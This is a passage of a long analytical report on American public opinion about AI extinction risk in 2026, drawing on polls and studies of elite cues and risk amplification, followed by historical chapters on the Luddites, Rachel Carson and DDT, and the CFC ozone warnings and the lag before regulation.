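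A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI near the top of their list. Subtracting them from everyone who expected extinction leaves about 2% of voters who also gave AI priority. The other 4% who gave AI priority, a majority of that group, did not think extinction likely, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

Some of the 27% probably didn't mean it, because ticking "likely" in a survey commits them to nothing. But a person can believe in a danger and see no way to vote on it, particularly if neither party has offered to do anything about it. Many people expect to die of heart disease and still don't name it as a political issue.

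Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, measures how important issues are to voters by asking about many of them at once. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). After Coxon's resignation in September, David Shor, who runs the firm's research, posted a new result on X. According to Johnston, it showed that AI's importance to voters had risen more in one week than in the past year.

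Without the underlying numbers, it is hard to say how large that jump was. Polls taken around the midterms suggest that the issue rose quickly from near the bottom of the list but was still far from the top. The firm's motives are also disputed. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, points out that the last slide of Blue Rose's report on AI is about which messages increase support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be careful with the firm's questions about messages, but it matters less for a ranking of issues, since a campaign gains nothing by misjudging what voters care about.

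Public attitudes to AI changed little that month. Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question in August and in the four days to 20 September, and the share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% to 39%, which could be chance given the three-point margin of error. Yet 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Coxon seems mainly to have made people think about a worry they already had.

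### How people come to a view

Americans as a whole did not warm to AI as its use spread. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who had never used AI fell from 51% to 38%. Opinion worsened fastest among young adults, most of whom use chatbots.

Frequent users are a little less critical than others. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users wanted more regulation, compared with 76% of people who never used AI. Support was highest, at 84%, among people who used it less than once a month. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether using AI makes people like it or people who already like it use it more.

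People also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. People have to judge the effect on society from what they hear from others, and much of that is news of incidents.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory of what happens to such news, which they called the social amplification of risk. The process begins with an event, such as an accident or a scientific report. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on information about the event, and each chooses what to include, interprets it and adds emphasis. Kasperson and colleagues compared these people to amplifiers in an electronic circuit, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. People then react to the version that reaches them. Their reactions can lead to effects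 such as lost sales, lawsuits and new laws, which may spread to other companies or even other technologies.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the usual example of public reaction exceeding the direct harm. It killed nobody, but it helped bring about stricter rules and years of opposition to nuclear power. Public reaction can equally fall short of the harm. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States but seldom makes the news.

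The events of 2026 fit this account well. The July break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, but OpenAI, METR and reporters described it in detail. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's September warning was much like earlier ones. But more people passed this one on, and the effects spread to sign-ups at PauseAI, a White House accord and a caucus in Congress. By attacking the fear of AI as groundless, Trump also amplified it, because he signalled to millions of people that it was worth arguing about.

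A strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable, so "amplification" does not have to mean exaggeration. Paul Slovic, one of Kasperson's co-authors, argued in 1987 that an accident matters partly because of what people learn from it about the chance of worse ones. People learn little from a train crash, even one that kills many, because they already understand trains. But a minor failure in a poorly understood system may show that nobody has it under control. People who became more afraid after the July break-in may have been responding to that kind of information rather than to the damage.

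The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because a warning's spread or failure to spread can always be attributed to somebody amplifying or weakening it. As with moral panic, nobody can show that a reaction is too strong without an independent estimate of the danger.

Politicians influence opinion through elite cues, the signals that people take from public figures they trust. The political scientist John Zaller described the process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). For a message to affect someone's answer to a pollster, the person has to hear it, accept it, and have it in mind when asked. People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side. As long as politicians broadly agree, attentive people in both parties shift their opinions in the same direction.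 Once party leaders disagree, attentive people are the first to divide along party lines.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope showed in 2019 how strong such cues can be. They told some people that Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one on the same subject. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they believed was his. But many people had no firm opinion on these policy questions, and a cue may have less influence on someone who fears losing a job.

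The cues on AI were mixed. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for federal action. This may help explain why ideology had little influence on people's preferences in Lundgren and Tallberg's study. Support for putting safety first depended much more on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was, and on how much they expected it to affect them.

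### What a public talk changed

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", gave a talk at Harvard about the book's argument. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event.

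About 180 people attended the event. Before and after it, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

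| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, perhaps because they were hearing the argument for the first time, or because they were more eager to please the speaker. Two of the ten experts (20%) lowered their estimate.

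The audience was far from typical, since people who attend a talk about AI killing everyone are likely to be worried already. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Soares was also studying the effect of his own speech. The result still suggests that an hour of argument can shift some people who know little about the subject, whereas the short passages in Field's survey barely changed anyone's mind.

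### Experts and the public

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered American voters. Both groups rated how likely and how damaging 18 possible disasters would be, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation. The voters rated them as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were keener to slow AI development.

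The voters rated every danger higher than the other group did, but the two groups put the dangers in much the same order. Both thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms, and more damaging if they happened.

The experts may not represent their field. The researchers wrote to 8,000 people who had published at leading conferences, and 1.5% took part. Opinion may also have changed in the two eventful years since.

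*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and gave risk less weight when judging whether a development was good overall. The two groups had similar views on medical diagnosis and on criminals using AI, but were far apart on letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions.

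Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about disasters, while Brauner and colleagues asked about developments of every kind. Their findings on likelihood therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though experts in the newer study thought the scenarios more probable than the public did. An expert can think that AI will do more than the public expects and that less of it will go wrong.

Some evidence counts against the view that the public exaggerates AI risk because it doesn't understand AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it. Experts also chose to work on AI, and many would lose income or standing if the public turned against it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their data can't show whether the voters were alarmist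 or the experts complacent.

Experts do not agree either. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question much like the one put to the Harvard audience, about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% but the average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

### Did the "hoax" message change anyone's mind?

Before September 2026, there was little partisan division over AI for Trump's message to build on. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but by June 2025 the gap had closed. prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces Pew's figures, which put the share who were more concerned than excited at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June 2026, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was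 advancing too quickly. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI as "not a polarized issue".

CBS polled people from 16 to 18 September, just after Trump's posts, and still found that opinions did not closely follow party. A month later the gap between the parties was 16 points on whether AI is bad for society and about 25 on whether it is developing too fast. One would expect this if Republicans had taken their cue from Trump and moved away from Democrats, as happened with climate change.

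The figures on speed seem to support this. Among people who gave YouGov an opinion in June, about 70% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's autumn figures were about half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats. The share had barely changed among Democrats but had fallen by about 20 points among Republicans.

But the two pollsters asked different questions, and people evidently responded to them differently. Only 1% told YouGov that AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in the AP-NORC poll. The midterm campaign, in which Democrats attacked data centres, could also have pushed the parties apart even if the word "hoax" had no effect.

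A proper test requires asking the same question before and after 14 September and reporting each party's results separately. Pew asked its question in June, while the ABC, AP-NORC and USC polls came afterwards. The Reuters/Ipsos figures for August and September combine the parties, so a fall among Republicans could have offset part of a rise among Democrats. The Economist and YouGov poll every week, and the best evidence would be later results for their June question.

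Most Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, even if Trump did persuade some of them that it would not take over. In October, 68% of Republicans told the USC researchers that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In AP-NORC's poll, most Republicans wanted the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and 67% of all adults disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue.

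## The Luddites and how their name became an insult

Max Tegmark, defending the pause letter in 2023, said people had kept quiet about AI because they feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the North between 1811 and 1816. They warned that employers were using machines to ruin their trades, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

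### Which machines they broke

The rising began among the framework knitters around Nottingham, who made stockings at home or in small workshops on frames rented from merchants called hosiers. The trade had used such frames for about two hundred years, and the knitters objected to what some hosiers did with them, not to the frames themselves. As the historian Carl Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they complained of low pay, payment in goods instead of cash, and the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a sheet of fabric made on extra-wide frames.

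The Luddites' protests began in February 1811, when knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, removed wire parts from the frames without breaking anything. They left the parts in churches, to be held until the hosiers met their demands. The hosiers did not give way, and on the night of 11 March a crowd destroyed about 60 frames. That November, one of the men attacking a hosier's house at Bulwell was shot dead, but the others got in and smashed all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone.

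By early 1812 the attacks had spread north, where workers did object to new machines:

| Area | Workers | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire, Leicestershire | Framework knitters | Wide frames, and other frames worked below the usual rates |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand | Shearing frames, which did the trimming by machine |
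| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers, joined by spinners and coal miners | Power looms in factories |

In April 1812 soldiers and guards beat off an attack on a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, and two attackers died. Some of the croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. Scattered attacks continued until 1816, when raiders wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, after which he moved the business to Devon.

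### Petitions, troops and hangings

Many of these workers had first tried legal means. A statute of 1551 banned gig mills, another machine that did part of the croppers' work, and other old laws restricted who could work in the woollen trades. Workers asked for these laws to be enforced, but Parliament suspended them from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage, and one of their petitions supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures, but the House of Commons turned them down in 1808. Trade unions had been illegal since 1799.

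Even during the rising, Nottingham knitters led by Gravener Henson got a bill against some of the hosiers' abuses through the Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it.

The government responded to the machine-breaking much more quickly. In March 1812 the Frame-Breaking Act raised the maximum penalty for destroying stocking or lace frames from 14 years' transportation to death. The poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords. The government also deployed 12,000 troops, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 prosecutors at York put more than 60 men on trial. The authorities hanged 17 of them, three for Horsfall's murder and the rest for the Rawfolds attack or for robberies, many of which were raids for weapons.

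Parliament kept removing the older protections. In 1813 it ended magistrates' power to set wages, and in 1814 it abolished compulsory apprenticeship in the trades that still had it. But it legalised unions in 1824 and banned payment in goods in many trades in 1831. The first minimum wages came in 1909, a century after the weavers had asked for them, and covered four trades, including lace finishing.

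This delay could have happened even if nobody had thought the workers irrational. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, Britain was at war with France until 1815, and many members of Parliament believed on principle that the state should not interfere with wages.

### Bargaining, lost causes and growth

Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, described much of the destruction as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund could not easily stop a whole trade by refusing to work. But a smashed frame earned its owner nothing, and strikebreakers could not use it. The town clerk of Nottingham wrote in 1814 that a strike could hurt a firm whose workers owned their frames, but that most firms owned the frames themselves, and destroying them was perhaps the most effective way to coerce such firms.

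Hobsbawm thought real hostility to new machines was rarer and more selective than popular legend suggests. In 1778–80, Lancashire rioters spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories.

His account fits Nottingham better than Yorkshire. The shearing frame replaced the skill croppers lived by, so a better wage agreement would not have saved them for long. In an 1817 petition, the croppers reported that 2,615 of the 3,378 in their trade in Yorkshire were out of work or only partly employed.

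In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson set out to rescue the Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He argued that they rose as Parliament was repealing the laws that had protected them and imposing free-market economics on working people. He also refused to judge a cause by whether it had won. The historian Randall quotes his remark that lost causes may offer insights into "social evils which we have yet to cure".

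It is fair to judge the Luddites by what they knew in 1811, but the old order they defended protected some workers at the expense of others. Wide frames let hosiers hire women, who were paid less than men. Griffin notes that the Luddites later destroyed some standard frames too, because women were working them.

Critics reply that if the Luddites had won, their descendants would have been poorer. Machines make cloth cheaper, so people buy more of it and have money left for other things, and employers hire to meet the new demand. Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment the "Luddite fallacy".

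Cotton spinning had gone much as this theory predicts. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn had to be woven, so handloom weaving boomed and employed many former spinners.

Hobsbawm mentions that employers in Norwich, in East Anglia, supposedly didn't introduce machines because they feared the weavers. By 1816, Griffin writes, competition from mechanised Yorkshire had left the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia almost completely without work. The industry's decline had other causes too, but it offers some evidence for the argument, which AI companies also make, that a technology refused in one place will be used in another.

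This is an argument against refusing machines. The Midlands Luddites mostly asked for measures like a ban on payment in goods or a minimum price for stockings, which would have held back growth much less.

### How long wages took to rise

Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 old pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers earned about 120 throughout. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that, adjusted for prices, the weavers' pay fell to about a quarter of its pre-1800 peak. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were asking Parliament for help and had a reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same poverty.

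Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' pay mostly on the power loom, but this is hard to reconcile with how early the fall began. Piece rates had been falling since 1800, yet their own figures show only about 2,400 power looms in Britain in 1813, compared with some 212,000 handloom weavers. Even if each machine did the work of three people, power looms did only about 3% of the weaving. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. They had neither a legal union nor a minimum wage in that period. Power looms made things much worse later, when their number reached at least 100,000 by 1833.

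David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him.

Historians still dispute how workers as a whole fared. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. In this account, owners of capital took most of the early gains.

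Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disagrees. He puts the growth in output per worker to 1840 at about 38% and finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. He thinks wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did, at a time when the population was growing three times as fast as before 1770. He also lists the rival estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840:

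- 12%, by Charles Feinstein
- 18%, using Feinstein's wages and Allen's prices
- 35%, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf
- 46.5%, by Gregory Clark

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher figures. But even Clark's is only 0.64% a year, or about 29% over a 40-year working life, and Feinstein's is about 8% over the same period. These are also averages across all trades, including those that no machine had touched. A knitter who was 25 when the rising began was 54 in 1840, about when wages started to keep pace with output by Allen's account, so the large gains went to the Luddites' children and grandchildren.

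### From General Ludd to the Luddite Award

The Luddites signed their letters as Ned Ludd, often giving him the title "General". A Nottingham newspaper reported in December 1811 that he was a youth who had smashed two frames in 1779, but there is no independent evidence that he did. One Luddite wrote to a Yorkshire mill owner in 1812 that the attacks would go on until Parliament put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". The writer was objecting to machinery that harmed ordinary people, not to all machinery.

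Other people soon dropped this qualification. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett argued in "A Letter to the Luddites" that there could be no solid objection to machinery. Hobsbawm writes that Manchester's manufacturers later exaggerated the riots because they liked to see themselves as heroes. By 1959 the word had come to describe a temperament, and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow could call literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" though few of them had a trade that a machine could take over. Some critics of modern technology adopted the word in that sense in the 1990s, including the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who smashed a computer on stage in New York.

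The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that later criticised Blue Rose's polling, used to give a Luddite Award each year for the worst ideas against technology. In January 2016 the award went to "alarmists" about AI, including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, after they received 27% of a public vote on ten nominees. ITIF (2016) accused them of stirring up "fear and hysteria" and warned that panic could discourage investment. That warning was misplaced, as funding for generative AI has since grown enormously.

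ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded in the same announcement that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites and called them pioneers of science and technology. Musk had helped to found OpenAI a month earlier. But Atkinson said they had given "aid and comfort" to a wider neo-Luddite impulse. He was therefore labelling them for their supposed association with other people, without answering their claim that AI could become dangerous.

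The other nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots, states that limited automatic number-plate readers and places that banned red-light cameras. A state can limit how the police use number-plate readers without opposing cameras or computers. But once somebody calls it Luddite, its legislators have to defend themselves against the charge of opposing progress instead of discussing who may track whose car. Much the same happened to the knitters of Nottingham, who worked with a machine every day and wanted to change the terms on which hosiers used it.

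Several writers have tried to reclaim the word "Luddite". Gavin Mueller defended the Luddites in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), and the technology journalist Brian Merchant retold their story in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). Merchant presents them as skilled workers who attacked the machines that employers were using to cut their pay, and compares those employers with today's technology companies. His account is closer to the historical record than the insult is, and it suits artists who want AI companies to ask and pay before using their work. It suits Stop AI less well, because the group wants superintelligence permanently banned rather than used on different terms. Stop AI more closely resembles the croppers, who wanted the shearing frame gone.

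### Lost livelihoods and physical danger

The Luddites had direct knowledge of the harm they warned about. A knitter knew what a hosier had paid him last year and what the same hosier was offering now, so he could judge as well as any economist whether he was getting poorer. People who warn that a chemical causes cancer, or that AI could escape human control, have to rely instead on experiments, models and arguments, any of which may be wrong. So the fact that the Luddites were right about their wages is not evidence that Hawking was right about AI.

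The usual reply to the Luddites, that the machines came anyway and made later generations richer, also fails to answer warnings that AI could cause human extinction. It can be a fair answer to someone who fears losing a job, though a hard one to hear. But it assumes that there will be later generations, which the people giving these warnings doubt.

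## Pesticides and the ozone layer: warnings that were ridiculed and then acted on

Rachel Carson warned in 1962 that pesticides were poisoning wildlife and perhaps people, and in 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans could thin the ozone layer. Critics called both warnings alarmist, but governments later banned most uses of the chemicals. Campaigners for a treaty on AI often cite the ozone case because countries agreed to act before anyone had proved the danger.

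### What Carson claimed

Carson was a marine biologist and a bestselling author. The New Yorker began serialising her book *Silent Spring* (Carson, 1962) in June 1962, three months before it came out. She explained that DDT, the best-known insecticide, breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, so animals store it and pass it on to whatever eats them or drinks their milk. In one of her examples, cows eat hay containing 7 to 8 parts per million of DDT. Their milk contains about 3 parts per million, but butter made from it may contain 65.

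She also argued that spraying becomes less effective over time because the toughest insects survive and breed. By her count, the number of insect species resistant to insecticides rose from about a dozen before 1945 to 137 by 1960. Among the mosquitoes that carry malaria, the number of resistant species rose from 5 to 28 in about four years.

Carson objected that people were spraying insecticides indiscriminately, with little research into the effects and without the consent of those exposed. She denied believing that insecticides "must never be used", and wrote that no responsible person would ignore diseases spread by insects.

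Parts of the book went beyond her evidence. She ranked chemical contamination with nuclear war as the central problem of the age, and claimed that the average person was storing potentially harmful amounts of DDT. Time's 1962 review, *Pesticides*, cited an experiment against her in which government doctors fed 51 convicts 200 times the normal amount. DDT built up in their bodies for about a year, after which they excreted it as fast as they took it in, and they felt no ill effects. The experiment was too small and short to show much about cancer, but it was evidence against her claim. On the evidence of 1962, she was right to warn about wildlife but partly exaggerated the danger to human health.

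### The attacks on Carson

The pesticide industry began to reply to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* before the book was published. In August 1962 the chemist Thomas Jukes (1962), in *A Town in Harmony*, parodied its opening chapter, a fable about a town where the birds have died. Jukes's town had no pesticides, and mosquitoes were about to infect its people with malaria. Its graveyard held children who had died of diphtheria and scarlet fever, which DDT does not prevent because insects do not spread them.

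Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, threatened to sue Carson's publisher for libel. Monsanto answered with "The Desolate Year", a parody in which farmers without pesticides cannot feed the country, and distributed 5,000 copies, according to Macmillan's *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer*. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, told CBS in April 1963 that if people followed Carson, they would return to the Dark Ages, and insects, disease and vermin would inherit the earth.

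These arguments concerned the consequences of giving up pesticides altogether, which Carson had not proposed. She enjoyed quoting a local newspaper report on the farm bureaus of two Pennsylvania counties, where everyone the reporter spoke to disapproved of her book without having read it.

Other critics attacked Carson personally, in ways that had no bearing on DDT's effects on birds. Time called her case "hysterically overemphatic". The Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* recounts that Ezra Taft Benson, a former agriculture secretary, wrote privately to former president Eisenhower that she was "probably a communist" and wondered why a "spinster" was so worried about genetics.

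White-Stevens argued against Carson that volunteers in the Audubon Society's Christmas bird count were recording nearly 1,200% more robins than two decades earlier. A real increase of that size would have weakened her case, but a count like this also rises when more volunteers take part. Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* reports that scientists quickly refuted the argument once it appeared in a journal in 1964.

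### From Kennedy's advisers to the DDT ban

President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee published *Use of Pesticides* (1963) on 15 May, less than eight months after the book. The report praises pesticides as remarkably effective against hunger and disease. But the panel also found that Americans who did not work with DDT had an average of 12 parts per million in their fat. Regulators had set legal limits for several pesticides on food without establishing a dose that was harmless to animals. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a product, the manufacturer could insist on registering it "under protest" and sell it with nothing on the label to warn the buyer.

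The panel recommended an orderly reduction in the use of persistent pesticides, with the goal of eliminating it. As a first step, it suggested that federal agencies restrict wide-scale use except where needed to control disease. The panel also credited Carson with making the public aware that pesticides were toxic, so the ridicule had evidently not put off the president's advisers.

Congress abolished protest registrations in 1964, but DDT stayed on sale. The Department of Agriculture, which approved pesticides, also had the job of helping farmers grow more. As late as 1969, the National Research Council's *Report of Committee on Persistent Pesticides* advised the department that some chemical pesticides would probably be needed for many years.

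Some of the best evidence came only after Carson's death in 1964. In 1967, the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that the eggshells of some birds of prey had become thinner since the late 1940s. The thin shells broke under the parents' weight. Experiments then showed that DDE, a chemical that DDT turns into, could cause the thinning. Meanwhile, campaigners on Long Island went to court over local spraying, with evidence that unhatched osprey eggs contained high concentrations of DDT, according to *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*, published by the Environmental Defense Fund, which the campaigners founded.

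The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, took over the decision, and on 14 June 1972 its head, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT from the end of the year. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) shows that American use had already fallen by more than 80%, from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971. The agency attributed this decline to resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions since 1969.

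The amount of DDT in Americans' food fell by 86% between 1970 and 1973, according to EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975). The number of bald eagle pairs in the United States outside Alaska rose from fewer than 500 in 1963 to about 10,000 in 2007, though laws against shooting eagles and disturbing their nests also helped. The famine that Monsanto had imagined did not happen. The harm to people remains less certain than the harm to birds. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015.

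### Did the ban cost lives to malaria?

Jukes argued in 1971 that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT and wreck the campaign against malaria. Libertarian think tanks later revived the charge, and a character in Michael Crichton's novel "State of Fear" (2004) says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler.

The 1972 order did not prohibit what Jukes wanted to protect, because Ruckelshaus exempted public health uses and let manufacturers keep exporting DDT. A 2001 treaty restricting DDT worldwide also exempts disease control. The ban cannot explain setbacks that came before it. Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964, when malaria had almost disappeared, and had an epidemic of more than half a million cases at the end of the decade. Mosquitoes were also becoming resistant, partly because farmers had sprayed so much DDT on their crops. Ending agricultural spraying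 could keep DDT useful against malaria for longer.

Jukes's point about prejudice is harder to dismiss, because a ban in a rich country can influence what donors will pay for. South Africa gives some idea of the harm that giving up DDT can do. It switched to another insecticide in 1996, a mosquito resistant to the replacement came back, and malaria cases multiplied until the country returned to DDT in 2000. This is a good reason to let health workers spray DDT inside houses, which neither Carson nor the EPA had opposed, but it does not show that anyone died because American farmers stopped spraying it on cotton.

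### How a spray can could damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, looked much safer than DDT. They were cheap and not poisonous, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them next, and published their answer in the journal Nature in June 1974:

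1. CFCs hardly react with anything and don't wash out in rain, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. A loose oxygen atom then pulls that oxygen away again and frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

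Because the chlorine comes out of these reactions unchanged, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone in the atmosphere.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The financial weekly Barron's ran a piece in 1975 comparing people who worried about ozone to Chicken Little, the nursery-tale bird who thinks the sky is falling. DuPont, which made about half of America's CFCs, was more careful. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for research that DuPont helped pay for. The company warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs, and pledged to stop making them if credible research showed a significant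 threat.

DuPont later explained that the theory predicted only gradual damage, so there was time to find out more. Waiting would be reasonable for a pollutant that disappears soon after people stop emitting it, but CFCs stay in the air for decades.

Consumers acted before the federal ban. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all such uses. Americans gave up little, since a pump or another propellant worked nearly as well. Most European governments rejected such bans.

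Then the effort stalled. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the rules to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an ozone loss of 16%. But in its 1982 and 1983 reports, the academy estimated a loss of only 2–4%. The Reagan administration was reluctant to add new rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Ideology and money contributed to the delay, but so did the academy's lower estimates, which were the best available at the time. Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than offset the decline in spray cans.

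In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were to blame. In 1986 the campaigner David Doniger warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident look like "a trash fire at the county dump". A small worldwide rise in skin cancer could kill more people than one reactor accident, though the comparison sounded wild.

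DuPont's scientists calculated that summer that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried. In September the company publicly supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered at least as much as science. The loss of the aerosol market had left too many factories making CFCs, which sold cheaply. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them, but customers would not pay that price until governments restricted CFCs.

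In 1987 DuPont was still telling Congress there was "no immediate crisis", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace study. Smith (1998) is therefore too flattering about that year in describing the company as lobbying from 1986 for a binding agreement and stronger commitments.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The proof came just afterwards. Research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) inside the ozone hole, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. Within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Doniger called this "a late conversion" in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

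Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and credits later revisions with making it work. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

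### How long each rule took

The governance lag is the time from the first well-supported public warning to the first binding rule that addresses it. For DDT it was about seven years, and for ozone just under four. But the first rules left most of each problem in place, so it helps to time the later ones too:

| Warning | Rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Carson, June 1962 | First federal restrictions on DDT, 1969 | About 7 years |
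| Carson, June 1962 | Order ending nearly all US uses, June 1972 | 10 years |
| Molina and Rowland, June 1974 | US ban on most CFC aerosols, March 1978 | 3 years 9 months |
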